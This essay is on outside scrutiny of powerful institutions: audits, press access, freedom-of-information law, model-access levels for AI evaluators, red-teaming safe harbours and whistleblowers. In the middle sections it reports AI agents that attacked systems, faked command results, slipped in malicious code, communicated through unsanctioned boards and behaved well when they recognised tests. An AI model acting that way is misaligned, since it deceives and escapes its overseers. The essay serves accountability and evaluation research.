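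An auditor's pass can be worthless. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have a serious hidden flaw. A competent auditor fails 60% of the flawed companies and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. She passes 84 companies, of which 8 are flawed, so a company that passes has about a 10% chance of a serious flaw, down from 20%. A second auditor fails 5% of companies whatever their condition. He passes 95, of which 19 are flawed, so a company that passes still has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. Both auditors pass most companies and fail a few, so customers could easily mistake the second for the first, and they would be safer if he had never reported.

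Few critics of AI auditing want to abandon it. Goodman and Tréhu think it could become a robust means of accountability. Farley and Lansang (2025) want governments to require audits by professionals who follow established standards under official oversight. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) say in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal audits are insufficient and prone to "safety-washing", and that external audits are better if the standards are credible.

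Power's account gives a reason to be wary of this remedy. A standards board that reads auditors' files is reviewing records of how auditors reviewed other records, and the extra layer helps only if somebody eventually examines the work itself. Adversarial evaluation does this better than most audits, because whether an attack on a safeguard succeeds doesn't depend on the records. METR and Redwood found the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring by examining the system directly, and a review of written policies would probably have missed them.

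If auditing is mostly ritual, audit results should be poor predictors of later failures. Power's thesis would be weaker if organisations with critical audits went on to have more accidents, frauds or breaches than similar organisations with clean ones, or if audits led to changes in the work that made failures rarer. By this test, EY's ten years of approving Wirecard's accounts support the thesis, but its refusal to approve them in 2020 is evidence against it.

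### Findings that nobody acts on

In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann compared the press to a searchlight beam that moves restlessly from one episode to another. He wrote that people could not govern a society by that light alone. Unlike Herman and Chomsky, he did not mainly blame owners or advertisers, and he pointed out that radical papers were no better.

Lippmann's explanation was that news signals that something has happened, while truth brings out the hidden facts and connects them so that people can act on the result. The two coincide only where an institution has already recorded events exactly. If the county clerk has a record of John Smith's bankruptcy, a reporter can state that he is bankrupt, but there are a hundred different ways to tell the story of why he failed. Lippmann thought it absurd to expect such a press to give every citizen, in half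 an hour a day, enough knowledge to judge every public question.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue that people who call for algorithmic transparency sometimes treat seeing a system as if it were the same as understanding it and being able to govern it. If a developer published all of a model's weights, readers would have billions of numbers and almost no explanation of the model's behaviour. Readers who did understand the model might still have no power over the company. Ananny and Crawford describe ten limits to transparency, including that an organisation can disclose so much that nobody finds the part that matters.

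Iraq is a more painful example, because the outsiders had good access and used it well. UN inspectors returned in November 2002. The nuclear inspectors, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), had a list of more than a hundred sites to visit. They tested rivers, canals and lakes for radioactive traces, examined samples of the aluminium tubes, and visited the places where Iraq made and stored rockets. In January 2003 the agency reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. It said the tubes appeared to be meant for rockets and were not directly suitable for centrifuges. The *New York Times* put its main article about this on page A10, and the invasion began ten weeks later.

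The inspectors had seen the evidence and reported it in time, but they did not persuade the people who decided on war. Better access for the inspectors would hardly have changed that. The same failure occurred on a smaller scale at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors had the facts and the power to act on them, but 31 findings remained unresolved.

Bentham would answer Lippmann that most people never need to understand a disclosure, because a lender, a court or a regulator can act on it. Wirecard collapsed without the general public having to understand its accounts. Lippmann himself still saw a use for scrutiny. He wanted institutions to keep a "running audit" of their own work, with records good enough for reporters to use and for others to check the reporters against. Rules that make AI developers log and report incidents follow this advice, because they let a reporter look up what she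 could otherwise only argue about.

Exposure has also had some visible influence on the AI industry. The AI Now Institute considers outside audits pivotal in galvanising advocacy about harms from AI, and cites, among others, ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software that predicts reoffending. But advocacy doesn't necessarily change conduct, so studies of effects have to measure conduct directly. The sceptics would lose this argument if organisations changed what they did after exposure and similar organisations that weren't exposed did not. The evidence against them would be especially strong if few people had read the report. Headlines, apologies and promises are compatible with Lippmann's view, so they aren't evidence for either side.

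### The case for discretion

Officials and executives who would rather keep outsiders away can argue nearly the opposite. They accept that exposure has consequences but worry that it will have the wrong ones.

Outsiders often see only part of the evidence, which can mislead even experts. The tubes were roughly the size of a centrifuge part, and recognizing that they were more likely meant for rockets required knowledge of Iraq's rockets. David Kay had spent no more than five weeks as an inspector in Iraq, in 1991, but before the war he confidently told reporters that new inspections were close to hopeless. After leading the American search for the weapons, he said that tough inspections were a key reason Iraq had largely stopped making them. AI evaluators can make similar mistakes if they read a few transcripts without knowing what the model was responding to, or if they leave much of the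 reading to AI agents, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

Outside evaluators can also leak confidential information, and a company can't undo a leak once a rival has seen its design. This is why Anthropic does not share its models' architecture with METR.

False accusations do the most damage to individuals. In March 1999 the *New York Times* reported suspicions that a scientist at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had passed secrets to China. The government dismissed the scientist, Wen Ho Lee, two days later and eventually jailed him for nine months, mostly in solitary confinement. It never charged him with passing secrets to China. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified data, prosecutors dropped the other 58 charges, and the judge apologised to him. Even the competent auditor in the example above would fail 12 flawed companies and 4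 sound ones, so a quarter of her accusations would be false.

These harms are real, but secrecy causes them too. The Bush administration had the tubes, the intelligence and the experts, and it still reached the wrong conclusion. Specialists in its own Energy and State Departments had doubts, and publicizing them earlier would have given the public a better picture. The suspicions about Lee also came from officials.

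Checkers can reduce the danger of a false accusation by showing the accused a draft, printing the reply, and correcting mistakes as prominently as they made them. The *New York Times* did badly on the last of these when it ran its editors' note about burying stories on page A10 on that same page. These steps don't prevent a design from leaking. To guard against leaks, it seems reasonable for a developer to make evaluators read sensitive material on its premises, though it could use the same excuse to restrict documents that are merely embarrassing.

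If the defenders of discretion are right, leaks and false accusations should become more common as evaluators see more. Their case would weaken if evaluators worked inside developers for several years without a leak that anyone could trace to them, and if later evidence overturned the evaluators' public findings no more often than it overturned the developers' own statements. METR's access at Anthropic is far too recent to settle the question.

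## How much outsiders are able to see

An outsider may need only one document to show that something went wrong, but to show that nothing went wrong, she needs nearly all of them and some reason to believe that the set is complete. Reporters mostly try to show that something went wrong, and they can often do it without permission. The public also asks evaluators to show that nothing went wrong, which is very hard unless the developer gives them access.

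### Freedom-of-information law

Freedom-of-information laws let people request government records without explaining why they want them. Sweden passed the first such law in 1766. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 covers federal agencies but not Congress or the courts. An agency normally has 20 working days to respond and must release a record unless one of nine exemptions applies, such as those for classified information, trade secrets and personal privacy. If the agency refuses, the requester can sue, and the agency must then justify its refusal to a judge.

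Officials cannot choose who requests a government record, but they run the search and make the first decision about what is exempt from release. Agencies often miss the deadline for responding, and a lawsuit can outlast the public's interest in the story. Requesters must also know enough to describe the record they want, and they have nothing to request if officials settled the matter in conversation and wrote nothing down.

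The scandal over British MPs' expenses shows how far a freedom of information law can help reporters. Three journalists asked for details of the claims, and the House of Commons resisted for more than three years before it lost in the High Court in May 2008. It then prepared to publish the files with members' addresses blacked out, but someone first leaked the full versions to the *Daily Telegraph*, which began publishing them in May 2009. The addresses let reporters see that some members had switched which house counted as their second home in order to claim for both. The official version would have hidden this, but without the legal case there might have been no set of files to leak.

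Freedom of information laws are much less useful for scrutinizing AI developers, because the U.S. Freedom of Information Act does not cover private companies. A reporter can ask a federal agency for what a developer has given it, but the agency can often withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made withholding easier in 2019, when it ruled that commercial information can be confidential even if releasing it would not cause substantial competitive harm.

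### Press passes

A press pass lets a reporter work inside a government building, watch events and question officials in person. American officials do not have to open their buildings to the press. But in 1977 a federal appeals court ruled that the White House, having provided press facilities, could not arbitrarily refuse a reporter a pass. It had to give reasons and let him respond. According to Associated Press' *Judge orders White House to restore access*, a government lawyer was still telling a court in September 2026 that access is "a privilege, not a right". Judges have disagreed about when officials may withdraw access because they dislike the coverage.

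After President Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America in January 2025, the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, kept using the old name while acknowledging the new one. According to *Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025), by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, on February 11 White House officials barred AP reporters from the Oval Office, Air Force One and other small spaces unless the agency changed its usage.

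The AP sued, and in April Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that if the government admits some journalists, it cannot exclude others because of their viewpoints, as Goudsward (2025) reported in *Judge lifts Trump White House restrictions on AP while lawsuit proceeds*. The White House then changed its rules for the press pool, the small rotating group that covers the president when space is limited. McFadden then declined to enforce his order any further, according to Straight Arrow News' *Judge won't enforce Oval Office access for the AP*.

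In June an appeals panel voted two to one to suspend part of McFadden's order, letting the White House exclude the AP from the Oval Office and similar spaces. Judge Neomi Rao reasoned that a president who gives an interview to a Fox News host does not owe one to an MSNBC host (Free Speech Center, *Appeals court hands AP incremental loss*). In July the full court declined to review the panel's decision. Judge Justin Walker pointed out that the decision set no precedent and did not settle the merits of the case (Roberts, 2025).

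Pool reporters watch events on behalf of journalists who cannot fit in the room, so a president who selects the pool by viewpoint influences what the rest of the press can report. Rao's comparison to interviews does not account for this, because an interview belongs to the outlet that gets it.

In September 2026 Trump barred CNN, Politico and MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) from the White House. Judge Timothy Kelly, a Trump appointee, ordered the White House to readmit them on September 24, but their reporters said a few hours later that they still could not get in. On October 13 Kelly blocked the ban until a trial. NPR's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House* (2026) reports that the ban affected more than 70 journalists and that Kelly used Trump's statements as evidence that Trump wanted to change the outlets' coverage. The government appealed, and the White House said the outlets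 could report perfectly well from outside.

The Pentagon's rules went further, because they concerned how reporters gather information. In October 2025 the Defense Department asked reporters to accept that it could treat them as security risks and revoke their passes for seeking information it had not authorised for release. Nearly every large news organisation refused and handed in its passes. The *New York Times* sued, and in March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled that the policy violated the rights to free speech and due process.

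The department soon closed the reporters' workspace inside the building, promised another in an annex, and required an escort for every visit (Blackburn, 2026, *Federal appeals court allows Pentagon to temporarily require escorts for journalists*). Friedman ruled on April 9 that the new rules were still unconstitutional. But appeals judges let the department keep requiring escorts during its appeal, first in April and again in July, in another two-to-one ruling (CBS News, 2026, *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*). The appeals court heard arguments on November 16, and one judge told the department it had "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing" (Dreid, 2026, *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'*).

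Judge Michelle Childs, who dissented in April, thought reporters could hardly verify sources or talk candidly to staff with an escort beside them. The Pentagon's spokesman said unauthorised disclosures had dropped meaningfully since it introduced its policy, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon can require reporters to be escorted during appeal process, judges rule* (2026). If he is right, the two sides largely agree that the rules stop reporters from learning things, but disagree about whether this leaves the public better off.

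Reporters without press passes can still do important work. In November 2025, weeks after its reporters had given up their passes, the *Washington Post* revealed that American forces had struck a suspected drug boat a second time, killing survivors of the first attack. The White House confirmed the second strike within days. A pass helps most with events that reporters have to see for themselves. The AP's chief Washington photographer, Evan Vucci, testified that the agency was "basically dead in the water on major stories", since photographers can't take pictures of what happens in a room if they are outside it.

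The threat of losing a pass may do more harm than the loss itself. Zeke Miller, the AP's chief White House correspondent, told the court he had noticed some reporters asking the president softer questions. If he was right, the exclusion influenced reporters who still had their passes. This was one witness's impression, and he worked for the plaintiff, but Herman and Chomsky's account of dependence on sources predicts the same thing.

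### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Some AI evaluators, like reporters at a press conference, can ask anything but see only the answers. They call this black-box access. It leaves out how the model produces them. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, and gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. It then picks a token and repeats the process.

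With grey-box access, an evaluator can see some of the model's probabilities or intermediate numbers, called activations, or fine-tune the model by training it further on her own data. With white-box access, she can read and alter all the activations. She can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to any part of the calculation would change the answer.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, that their choice of prompts biases the result, and that they may misjudge why the model answered as it did. By 2026, evaluators had gained longer access in some cases and could sometimes read models' reasoning, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026)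 found that developers still often restricted them to black-box access. The table draws mainly on that paper.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What she can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning, or with safety filters off | That a model can do something dangerous, or that a safeguard fails | Rare behaviour, and backdoors (hidden triggers that change what a model does) |
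| Grey-box | Also see some probabilities and activations, and fine-tune on her own data | How likely particular answers are, and a more reliable upper limit on ability | Anything that shows only in the parts she cannot inspect |
| White-box | Also read and change all activations, use gradients, and test safety filters separately | Hidden abilities and weaknesses that prompts alone would miss | How the company trained the model, where it uses it, and how staff respond to alarms |

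Suppose that a dangerous answer is 20 tokens long and that the model gives each token in turn a probability of 60%. The chance that it produces exactly this answer is

0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.000037, or about 1 in 27,000.

A black-box evaluator who sends the prompt 1,000 times has a 96% chance of never seeing the answer. A grey-box evaluator can read the 20 probabilities and multiply them to find that, if a million users sent the prompt, about 37 would get the answer. That figure is a minimum, because the model could express the same dangerous idea in many other words.

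When a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, an evaluator cannot tell whether it could answer if it didn't refuse. She can fine-tune the model to stop refusing and then ask again. This test matters most for models that users can also fine-tune, or whose weights might be stolen.

Evaluators with white-box access should find more problems than those with other kinds of access, but nobody has measured how many more they find in the leading companies' unreleased models. Much of the evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues sorted access into levels by reviewing published work and consulting experts, so their levels are best read as informed judgement.

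Access to a model's internals also does not show how the company behaves. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to also see material outside the model, such as its training methods and documentation. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of useful information: training data, the settings and tools the model runs with, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. In one case of minimal disclosure, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With full test reports, an evaluator could check such an assurance and see whether the company had published only the results it got with safeguards switched on.

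Time limits what evaluators can do. Under the European Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week they can run tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version the evaluators never saw.

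Any of these tests can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests, and always behaves well in those it recognises. Evaluators will see it misbehave in only 0.2% of tests, and running more of the same tests will make them more confident in the wrong figure. Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Records of the model's ordinary use and more realistic tests can help. Evaluators with white-box access may also find signs of recognition in the model's activations, if they know what to look for.

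### Testing without permission

Anyone with an account can test a model once it is on sale. These testers see the public product with its filters on, so they may not be able to tell whether the model can't do something dangerous or a filter is blocking it. Usage limits may also stop them from sending enough prompts for a reliable estimate. But the developer did not choose them, and they don't need the developer to invite them back.

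An outsider who tests an AI system's safeguards has to try to get around them, which developers' terms of service commonly forbid. The film artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. The company closed his account after he published his first results, then closed another that he opened to continue the work.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who test AI models in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, they called on companies to promise not to sue these researchers (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). The second promise matters because a company can stop the work the same day by closing an account, without going to court.

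Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let independent bodies such as universities decide who qualifies as a researcher, or at least give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Either would take part of the decision away from the company, though the first would help reporters and amateurs without a university affiliation less.

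Developers have gone part of the way towards giving outside researchers a safe harbour. OpenAI's 2023 scheme for rewarding reports of software flaws excluded jailbreaks. By 2025 it was offering $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, and Anthropic had run a similar scheme. But OpenAI chose the participants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements, so OpenAI's offer was closer to negotiated access than to a safe harbour.

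Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Code of Practice promise to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models and not to retaliate, legally or technically, over their tests or published findings. Evaluators must meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential user data. This gives them a safe harbour, but they have to apply for access under criteria the developer publishes, and developers that have not signed make no such promise.

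American law offers researchers less. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI models because, it said, the researchers' problems came mainly from account bans and terms of service, which the copyright rule did not control. This supports Longpre and colleagues' proposal, since only the companies or new legislation could remove those obstacles.

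### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented example of what outsiders can learn from a developer's internal records in a short time. Wijk and colleagues described their working conditions in unusual detail.

They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on July 29. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and whether they cooperated. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the cybersecurity test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

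OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. It had reasons for both dates, but they excluded relevant events. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they went on compromising its own systems after July 13. The investigators also could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how good its internal investigation was, or what remedies it planned. The public therefore learned a lot about what the agents did but much less about why OpenAI had failed to stop them. In particular, the investigators had no authority to ask why cybersecurity tests resumed in July despite the warning signs in May.

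OpenAI had planned only one visit, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. It supplied about 285 transcripts, which are records of what each agent did and how it reasoned, for this visit and a second one on August 5 and 6. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they can show how the attacking agents worked but are a poor guide to how most agents behaved. Agents that never attacked anything are less likely to be included.

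The investigators pointed out in a draft that their evidence was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back on August 15 and 16 and gave them a broader set of transcripts, found by searching for agents that had used the main message board. They now had about 1,300 transcripts, about a thousand of them new, and only eleven days until publication.

The investigators also estimated how much was missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If the transcripts had large gaps, many messages would have had no traceable author. They concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages and that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is better than taking a company's word that it has handed over everything, although OpenAI supplied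 both the messages and the transcripts. The method could not detect activity that left no message on that board, and the investigators knew that agents had sometimes communicated elsewhere.

The AI agents that did most of the reading for the investigators ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, describing an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private project, did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive. The investigators caught these mistakes but expected there were others.

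The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, although it was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not catch it lying, but they doubted they would have noticed. With more time, they might have checked its work against that of models from other developers.

Some of the records may also have been false. About 7% of the transcripts contained command results that agents had faked. The investigators found only fakes that were obvious, small-scale tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. By July 19, agents had also gained control of the system that held the message board, which OpenAI did not copy until July 20. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way, but they could not be certain.

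The investigators' access was also limited. They could not query the internal model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents, which OpenAI had shut down after the attack. They had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its infrastructure themselves. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming, but the agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's decisions about safety.

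The access was enough to answer most of the seven questions, with some uncertainty, but too narrow to judge OpenAI. OpenAI deserves credit for the second and third visits, which greatly improved the result, but the original plan didn't require them. If OpenAI had disliked the first draft, it could have declined to arrange more visits, and the investigators would have had to publish from the 285 transcripts or not at all.

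### The security cost of access

Developers often cite security as the reason for such limits. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven dangers. Outsiders might steal a model, copy its abilities, alter it, or learn how to defeat its safeguards. They might also expose information by accident, have their login details stolen, or keep their access after the work ends. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, published the report with support from Google.

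Deeper access makes some of these dangers worse. Charnock and colleagues point out that researchers have used the token probabilities a model returns to work out details of its internal design. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing has made a version that criminals would want, and they may be able to learn from her notes how to do the same. METR disclosed security incidents of its own in August 2026, so a developer has good reason to ask how an evaluator will protect what it receives.

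But the size of the extra risk is uncertain. Hurel and colleagues based their severity ratings on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including developers and evaluators. They note a gap between publicly identified risks and those that might exist. Their ratings can help a company decide which precautions to take first, but they do not show how often evaluators leak.

A developer's own staff already create much of the same risk of leaks as outside evaluators. If 1,000 employees can read a sensitive system and each person is equally likely to leak, admitting six evaluators raises the expected number of leaks by 0.6%. This calculation understates the risk from an evaluator that works with several developers, which could carry ideas from one to another. A hacker who broke into it might also obtain secrets from all of those developers, and a small nonprofit may have weaker defences than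 a large company.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these dangers with precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, escorts, secure reading rooms and logs of what visitors do. They also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already volunteer for outside assessments. This second argument is weak, because companies volunteered for the access they were comfortable giving, and that is little evidence of the value of access they have refused.

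The precautions also differ in how much they interfere with the work. A rule that sensitive files must stay on the premises prevents most accidental leaks while letting an evaluator read everything she needs. "Least privilege", which both groups recommend, gives each person only the information her task requires. It suits a test with a fixed plan but can obstruct the investigation of an incident. Developers that restrict copying more tightly than reading would get much of the protection while interfering less with the investigation.

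Technology may eventually ease the conflict. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, though the evaluator would still have to know what to test for. Cryptographic proofs could confirm facts about training data without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues think both technologies need to become more efficient and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale.

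## Employees and sources who talk to outsiders

A developer's employees usually know better than an outside evaluator where to start looking, even if she can read every file. Reporters often can't ask for a document until someone tells them it exists. Insiders also know things that nobody wrote down, such as who objected to a decision and what answer they got.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Altman in late October. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in August, when it answered an earlier letter from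 one of the same lawmakers. METR and Redwood had investigated from inside the company, but their agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's decisions about safety, so a newspaper was better placed to report the warnings than they were.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) tried to count how often employees expose wrongdoing. They started with 2,171 lawsuits shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept the 501 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed dismissed suits, settlements below $3 million and several other kinds of weak or unsuitable case. This left 216 alleged frauds. The companies almost never admitted wrongdoing, so some cases may have involved gross negligence or mistakes rather than fraud.

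To find out who exposed each fraud, they read about 800 news articles per case and looked for whoever had started the revelations. This was sometimes not the person the public remembers. For example, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the executive widely known as the whistleblower. They credited short sellers instead when these investors had placed unusually large bets against a company's shares beforehand. A research assistant and at least one author classified each case separately, and the authors classified all of them again a year later. Share prices fell by an average of about 20% around the dates they chose, which suggests that they had mostly found the right moment.

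In 64 cases the company's own managers or board revealed the problem. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
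| Industry regulators and similar bodies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 11.2% | 7.6% |

Employees probably helped expose more fraud than these figures suggest. Dyck and colleagues credited the media when a story named no other source, but they could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off the reporter. An article based on an insider's documents, like some of the Wirecard stories, could therefore count as the newspaper's own discovery if it did not mention the insider.

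But most employees who know about a fraud say nothing. Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. Suppose that five honest employees know about each one, and that each independently has a 2.5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.12, or about 12%.

That happens to be the share of all 216 cases that employees exposed. If each employee's chance doubled to 5%, the total would rise to about 23%. An outsider needs only one person to talk, so a small change in how safe employees feel could greatly change how much the public learns.

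Employees have good reasons to stay quiet. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. In ten of the 27 employee cases the study examined closely, the whistleblower stayed unnamed. Half of the auditors who spoke up lost the client within about a year, compared with 15% of auditors at companies where another outsider exposed the fraud. The 17 journalists who broke these stories, however, had somewhat better careers over the next three years than colleagues in similar jobs.

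Money seems to have encouraged employees to speak. Under the federal False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million. These rewards matter most in healthcare, where companies bill the government heavily. Employees exposed seven of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%), but only 14% of the others. The healthcare sample is small, but the difference remained when the study took account of regulation and company hierarchies. The rewards did not seem to encourage baseless accusations, since a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in healthcare than in other industries.

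The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened legal protection against dismissal for employees of listed companies, but this had no visible effect. Employees' share of exposures fell from 18% before the act to 13% afterwards. Only five employee cases came in the later period, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, a law that protects a whistleblower's current job does little to stop colleagues from shunning her or other employers from refusing to hire her.

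The study also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, frauds that companies stopped before the public heard of them, and frauds that fear of exposure prevented. Many frauds may go undiscovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only a third of corporate frauds normally come to light, based on the closer scrutiny that Arthur Andersen's former clients faced after the accounting firm collapsed. If employees knew about most of the undetected frauds, they stay silent even more often than the earlier figures imply.

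Employees could matter more for exposing AI safety problems than for exposing fraud. Short sellers and analysts look for trouble in public accounts, but a developer's accounts would not show that it had ignored an alarm during a test. If the test harmed nobody, there might be no lawsuit, and the case would then be missing from a sample like this one.

### Protecting a reporter's source

A reporter can promise a frightened employee not to name her. In the United States, at least in federal criminal cases, the reporter may have to go to jail to keep that promise.

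Paul Branzburg, a Kentucky reporter, watched two people make hashish and promised not to identify them. A grand jury, a group of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, ordered him to testify. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the First Amendment did not excuse him or two other reporters from testifying. Justice Byron White argued that grand juries need everyone's evidence. He also worried that an exemption for reporters would make courts decide who counts as a journalist, even though press freedom belongs to a lone pamphleteer as much as to a large newspaper.

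Justice Lewis Powell cast the fifth vote but wrote separately that judges should weigh press freedom against the need for testimony in each case. Many lower courts used his opinion to develop a qualified "reporter's privilege", under which a party seeking a source's name may have to show that the name matters and can't be obtained any other way. The privilege is much stronger in civil lawsuits than before grand juries. Nearly every state protects sources in its own courts. The PRESS Act, which would have protected them in federal courts, passed the House in January 2024 but failed in the Senate.

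This privilege sometimes protects sources who are powerful or dishonest. Judith Miller, whose reporting on Iraq's aluminium tubes had relied heavily on the administration, spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for refusing to identify Vice President Cheney's chief of staff as a source. When Wen Ho Lee sued the government for leaking accusations against him, reporters refused to name the officials responsible, and five news organisations paid $750,000 as part of the settlement. A rule that let courts identify only bad sources would have helped Lee, but it would also discourage some good ones, because an employee deciding whether to call a reporter cannot know how a judge will later describe her.

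Courts offer little protection in leak investigations, so the Justice Department's own rules matter a great deal. From 2021 the department barred prosecutors, with narrow exceptions, from using subpoenas or warrants to obtain reporters' newsgathering records. Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew that ban in April 2025. Under a new rule that followed in May, prosecutors may again demand reporters' records and testimony, though they should first try other sources and normally give the reporter notice. Reporters cannot sue to enforce these limits.

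Prosecutors have since used the wider powers. In January 2026 the FBI searched a *Washington Post* reporter's home and seized her electronic devices, according to *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say* (Durkin Richer and Tucker, 2026). The Justice Department also ordered Ellen Nakashima of the *Post* and reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to testify before a grand jury. It withdrew those orders in June after the newspapers challenged them, according to an official quoted in *DOJ Drops Grand Jury Subpoenas To Force Post, WSJ Reporters To Testify* (SEJ, 2026). The department did not publicly explain the withdrawal.

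In July the department defended further subpoenas, this time to *New York Times* reporters, by saying that it was pursuing the people who leak classified information, not the reporters (The Right Scoop, *DOJ responds to NY Times over reporters being subpoenaed*, 2026). Some leaks do endanger people, and officials who promised to keep secrets have no general right to break that promise. But sources can take no reassurance from the statement, since they are the people the department wants to find. The search of the reporter's home probably worried them more than the subpoenas did, because a subpoena usually concerns one story, while a seized phone may reveal everyone who has contacted its owner.

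Investigators can also identify a source through colleagues, phone records or document logs, even if the reporter stays silent. TheWrap's *DOJ Intensifies Criminal Probe Into Supreme Court’s Politico Leak* describes a new attempt, in November 2026, to find out who gave Politico a draft of the Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling. Prosecutors have sought testimony from people who worked at the court. The court's own inquiry had interviewed 97 employees without finding the source.

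### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 letter

Private employers have other ways to keep people quiet, including dismissal. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI had used this as a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board.

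A month later the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had removed it from its recent exit documents.

In June, thirteen current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while there was so little government oversight. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* lists their four demands: no retaliation against people who raise concerns, an anonymous way to report risks, a culture of open criticism, and no agreements that stop employees from speaking out. The signatories wanted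 anonymous reports to go to the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, which could be an outside evaluator.

### The three dismissals of October 2026

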